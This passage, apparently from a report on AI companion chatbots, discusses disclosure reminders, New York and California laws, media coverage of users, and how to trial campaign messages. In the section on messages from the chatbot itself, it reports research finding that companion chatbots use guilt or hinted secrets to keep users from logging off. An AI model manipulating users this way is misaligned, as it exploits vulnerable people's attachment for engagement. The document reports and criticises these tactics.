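The argument for reminders applies even to users who know they are talking to AI. Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker quoted in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, accepts that people know this but thinks they gradually start to treat the AI as if it had emotions. He thinks a reminder interrupts this before an attachment grows. An expert panel of the American Psychological Association has also encouraged developers to build in these reminders, according to Kokal.

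Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argued against relying on reminders in a February 2026 opinion paper, which UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises. Their argument starts with the fact that users become attached even when they know their companion is software. This doesn't quite answer Bores, because a reminder might work by interrupting people rather than informing them.

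They also argue that reminders could strengthen the bond. People confide in chatbots because software won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes people feel closer. A "this is not a human" notice could therefore reassure someone that it is safe to keep confiding. Raveendhran and Foulk's experiments support only part of this, because participants feared judgement less from AI but did not visibly open up more. If reminders tell users nothing new, it is also hard to see how they could change how much users confide, except by bringing a known fact back to mind. Bores relies on the same process but expects the opposite result.

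Their most serious worry is that reminders will cause distress. Some users take comfort in a companion and are sad that it is artificial, and a reminder may arrive when they feel most alone. The young man who had given up his medication disliked such reminders. Campos-Castillo fears that a vulnerable person could even think of suicide as a way to join the companion, and mentions a young person whose final message expressed such a wish. We can't tell from that message whether a reminder played any part, but it is a good reason to be careful about when reminders appear.

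New York's law has no exception for a user in distress, but it lets companies send the notice early. They could send it during a lull in the conversation instead of waiting until the three-hour mark, when the user might be in the middle of a confession. If the user mentions suicide, the company must refer them to a crisis service, as Counsel Stack's *New York § 1701* sets out, and that referral should come before the notice.

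Campos-Castillo told Higley that there was no clear evidence that reminders stop people from forming attachments. The evidence that reminders do harm is indirect. Laestadius told Kokal that this is hard to study because the people of most interest are in emotional crisis and the companies have the data. She wants companies to share the data with researchers and to commit in advance to publishing the findings, whatever they are.

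For now, a plain notice at the start that the user is talking to a chatbot is easy to defend, because people are entitled to know that. Laestadius wants to ban chatbots that lie about it. It is less clear whether repeated reminders help adults who are attached to a chatbot.

### "It is only a program"

Banks and Li (2026) tested something close to this phrase in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*. They invited passers-by at fairs, shops, campus centres and a museum to try an AI companion called Jackie. Only two of the 46 participants regularly used a companion. Half of the participants, chosen at random, first read that Jackie draws on a database and simulates social functions "without any mind or emotion behind it". The others read that Jackie reflects, responds thoughtfully and has a warm personality based on a deep mind and emotion. Everyone then chatted with the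 same Replika character for 15 minutes.

Afterwards they rated Jackie's potential as a companion. People who had read about a mind gave higher ratings for connection, meaning feeling in step with Jackie and cared for (a medium-sized effect, p = 0.04). The description made no clear difference to whether people thought Jackie could inspire or improve them. Ratings were low in both groups, so most newcomers were sceptical.

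Because nobody in the experiment got a neutral description, it can't show whether "no mind" put people off or "deep mind" drew them in. The descriptions also didn't have a very lasting effect on how participants saw Jackie. When participants later chose between calling it a warm entity or a sophisticated program, the two groups did not differ reliably.

Still, the result gives some support to rules about how companies introduce their products. If a line or two before the first chat can make a companion seem more caring, advertising it as a partner with feelings may affect users more than a notice three hours into the conversation. The phrase will probably have less effect when relatives use it, because the participants had known Jackie for only 15 minutes. Someone who has talked to Max every night for a year has much more experience to judge him by than a description.

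Banks and Li doubt that repeated reminders help much when scepticism is already high. They suggest it may be better to leave open whether an AI has a mind, to avoid spoiling support that some users value. Forty-six short conversations are limited evidence for this. Leaving the question open would also suit companies that make money when a companion seems to care.

### Messages from the chatbot itself

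A companion can also suggest a break in its own voice, and users may accept that more readily than a legal notice. Laestadius told Kokal that Replika users were most distressed when a companion behaved erratically and broke the illusion, and that some described feeling suicidal. A character that suddenly recites a disclaimer after months of affection might distress users in a similar way.

Advice in the companion's voice can hurt too, as it did when one woman's chatbot kept telling her to love someone in the real world. A prompt should probably bring up someone the user knows without sending the user away. "You said it was your cousin's birthday. Did you get hold of her?" does this, while "You should talk to real people" sounds like the end of the relationship. This is a guess from one case, and no published experiment supports it. Such personal prompts may also be harder to provide for children,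 because California's new law turns off a companion's memory of earlier conversations by default.

Companies have published some results, mostly about what their chatbots write. OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. That October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, it reported automated tests on more than a thousand difficult conversations in which users seemed emotionally reliant on the chatbot. An updated model met OpenAI's own standard for a good response 97% of the time, up from 50%. The tests could not measure whether users closed the app or called a friend.

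Independent research shows that a chatbot's words can keep people from leaving. Julian De Freitas, who led the experiments on loneliness, and his colleagues studied how companion chatbots reply when users say goodbye (*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, 2025). Replies that used guilt or hinted at a secret kept people engaged up to 14 times as much as a plain farewell did. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment.

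So companies should probably remove such replies before they add break prompts, since a prompt does little good if it is followed by a plea to stay. For children, California's new law will require companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

### How journalists and campaigners describe users

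When a journalist writes about companion chatbot users, everyone they know can read it. A fair description begins with what the person does and says. "She loves a chatbot and knows it is software" is accurate for many users. "She thinks her chatbot loves her back" is a claim about her beliefs, and the reporter should check it with her. Words such as "addict" and "delusional" belong in a story only if a clinician has used them about that person.

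The choice of cases also matters. The *60 Minutes* report put the professor with an AI husband in the same programme as the boy who died. Viewers could easily conclude that an attachment like the professor's leads to a death like the boy's. A reporter who needs both cases can say that most attached users are not in danger.

Where a product's design is at fault, it makes sense to blame the design, which can be done without insulting users, and reporters can often check the details. Chen and Hiniker describe an app, Nika AI, whose companions write a journal entry about their feelings once a conversation passes fifty exchanges. They also recall that the dating company Match Group sent people teasers such as "someone likes you" to get them to come back or pay. American regulators responded by restricting the company's advertising and making subscriptions easier to cancel.

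Blaming the design can still insult the user. LaCasse reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's new law, she promised to keep minors from "chatbots that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends". A teenager who loves one may take this to mean that they fell for a trick. A campaigner can describe the tactic and also acknowledge what the person got from the companion: "The app pleaded with her when she tried to log off. She says it also got her through the winter."

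Mistakes about safety rules could make people more secretive. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But under the law's text, when a threat is credible and imminent, a company may either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. A teenager who believes that every dark remark goes straight to their parents may stop making such remarks to anyone.

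### Suicide, sources of help and stigma

Stories that mention a suicide should always tell readers where to get help. Under reporting guidelines, journalists should also leave out the method, keep the story off the front page where possible, and avoid blaming the death on a single cause. Avoiding a single cause is hard when a lawsuit blames a chatbot, but a reporter can attribute the claim to the family and mention what else is known about the person's life.

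Such guidelines probably save lives. In 1987, after years of dramatic stories about suicides on Vienna's underground, Austrian experts persuaded newspapers to tone down their coverage. Suicides and attempts there were about 80% lower in the second half of that year than in the first, and stayed low. Vienna had no comparison group, so some of the fall may have had other causes. Later Austrian research linked stories about people who had got through a suicidal crisis to slightly fewer suicides. A profile of someone who nearly died and then found help may therefore do some good that a story about a death can't.

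Ending a story about a contented user with a suicide hotline number implies that she is ill. For a story about people who stay up too late, a support group or advice on sleep would suit more readers, with a crisis line only if the story touches on despair.

Campaigns can reduce stigma, but slowly. For more than a decade, Time to Change encouraged people in England to talk openly about mental illness. Attitudes measured in national surveys improved by about 0.2 standard deviations between 2009 and 2019. Because the campaign was national, there was no randomized control group, so other changes in those years may account for part of the improvement.

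Contact with the stigmatized group seems to be important for reducing stigma. *Disclosure is not destigmatization* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a few studies in which chatbots designed to reduce stigma towards mental illness led people to blame and fear patients less, through guided contact, education or taking another person's perspective. A campaign about people who use companion chatbots could likewise let several of them talk about their lives, including the dull parts. It should not promote the chatbots, because accepting people who use a product is different from recommending it.

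### Rewriting a headline

The invented headline "Sad, Single and in Love With a Chatbot: Inside the World of AI's Desperate Dates" insults companion users by calling them sad and desperate. It also calls them single, which is often wrong, since some are married. "Inside the World" makes them sound like strange outsiders. A reader who has an AI companion would see the newspaper's contempt and learn nothing about companions.

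If the story is about apps that plead with users, a better headline would be "Some AI companions beg users not to log off". It criticises a product for something a reporter can verify, and it gives attached readers a reason to click because they may have seen their own companion do it. If the story is about the users, "Why some people fall in love with chatbots, and why some want to stop" covers both those who are content and those who are dependent.

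The mocking headline might get more readers, as an editor could point out, but it would insult deeply attached readers before they reached any warning further down the page. Such a warning is meant mainly for them.

### Testing a message before release

A charity that has made a video about AI companions can start by showing it to a dozen companion users and asking what it implies about people like them. This test costs little and catches insults that the charity's staff missed, but detecting small or delayed effects requires a randomised trial.

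In the trial, a random half of the volunteers would watch the video and the other half would watch an unrelated one of the same length. Everyone should answer questions about their attachment before watching, because the video might change how they describe it. The charity also needs a plan for anyone who becomes distressed.

| Outcome | When to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reactance | Straight afterwards | The standard questions about threat and anger |
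| Intended use | Straight afterwards | "How many evenings next week do you expect to talk to your companion?" |
| Willingness to confide in a person | Straight afterwards and a month later | "If tomorrow went badly, who would you tell?" |
| Human contact | A month later | "On how many of the past seven days did you eat with somebody?" |

The third question needs to ask about talking to other people. Chen and colleagues point out that someone may find it easier to tell a chatbot about their distress and still hide it from family and doctors. If the charity asked only how comfortable people felt talking about their problems, a video that sent them back to their chatbot companions could look like a success.

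People's intentions to use a chatbot less are weak evidence that a message works, as smokers' promises to quit have shown. Volunteers could share the time their phones record for each app. Less time on chatbot apps would be a good sign only if their contact with other people held steady or rose.

The new laws will produce some data, but not on whether warnings and referrals help users. From July 2027, companies must tell California each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, but not what happened to those users. By 2028 they must also test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. Those tests may not show whether the features change behavior, because a child can find and understand a break reminder and still ignore it.

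### How an average can hide harm

The charity should report the results for deeply attached people separately, because a good average can conceal harm to them. Suppose that 90% of viewers improve by 0.10 standard deviations on some measure of well-being and the other 10%, all deeply attached, get worse by 0.30. These numbers are invented. The average change is:

0.90 × 0.10 − 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.09 − 0.03 = +0.06

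The video harmed 1,000 of its 10,000 viewers, each by three times as much as any other viewer gained. Those 1,000 are the people the charity most wanted to reach, yet the video looks mildly helpful overall.

The average also depends on who watches. It falls to zero if a quarter of viewers are deeply attached, and to −0.10 if someone posts the video on a companion forum where half the viewers are. A message could therefore succeed in a general survey and then do harm where it matters most. The experiment on counter-narratives against ISIS raised the same concern, though its evidence of backfire was shaky.

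### How many people a test needs

The smaller the effect, the more people a trial needs. For two equal groups, the usual formula is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here n is the number of people in each group and d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 393 people per group, or 786 in all. By the same formula, Banks and Li, with groups of 23, could reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 or more, which is very large for a few lines of text.

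A trial needs far more participants to find out whether a message affects attached people differently, because it has to compare two effects, each estimated from only part of the sample. To detect a difference of 0.2 between the effect on attached people and the effect on everyone else, it would need about 1,570 people per group if half of them were attached, and about 4,360 if only a tenth were.

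The charity can save money by deliberately recruiting attached people. In the invented example, the two effects differ by 0.40, from +0.10 to −0.30. Detecting that difference would take about 1,090 people per group if a tenth of the sample were attached, but about 393, the same number as the simple trial, if half were. The charity would then have to weight the results to estimate the effect on the general public, where attached people are much rarer.

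Many charities couldn't recruit even that many people, and a small trial can miss real harm. With 40 attached people in each group, a result of exactly zero would still be compatible with harm of up to 0.44 standard deviations, which is worse than the harm in the example. The charity should therefore publish the full range of effects consistent with its result instead of announcing that it found no harm. If it has several versions of the video, it can pick the one that companion users found least insulting in the first interviews.
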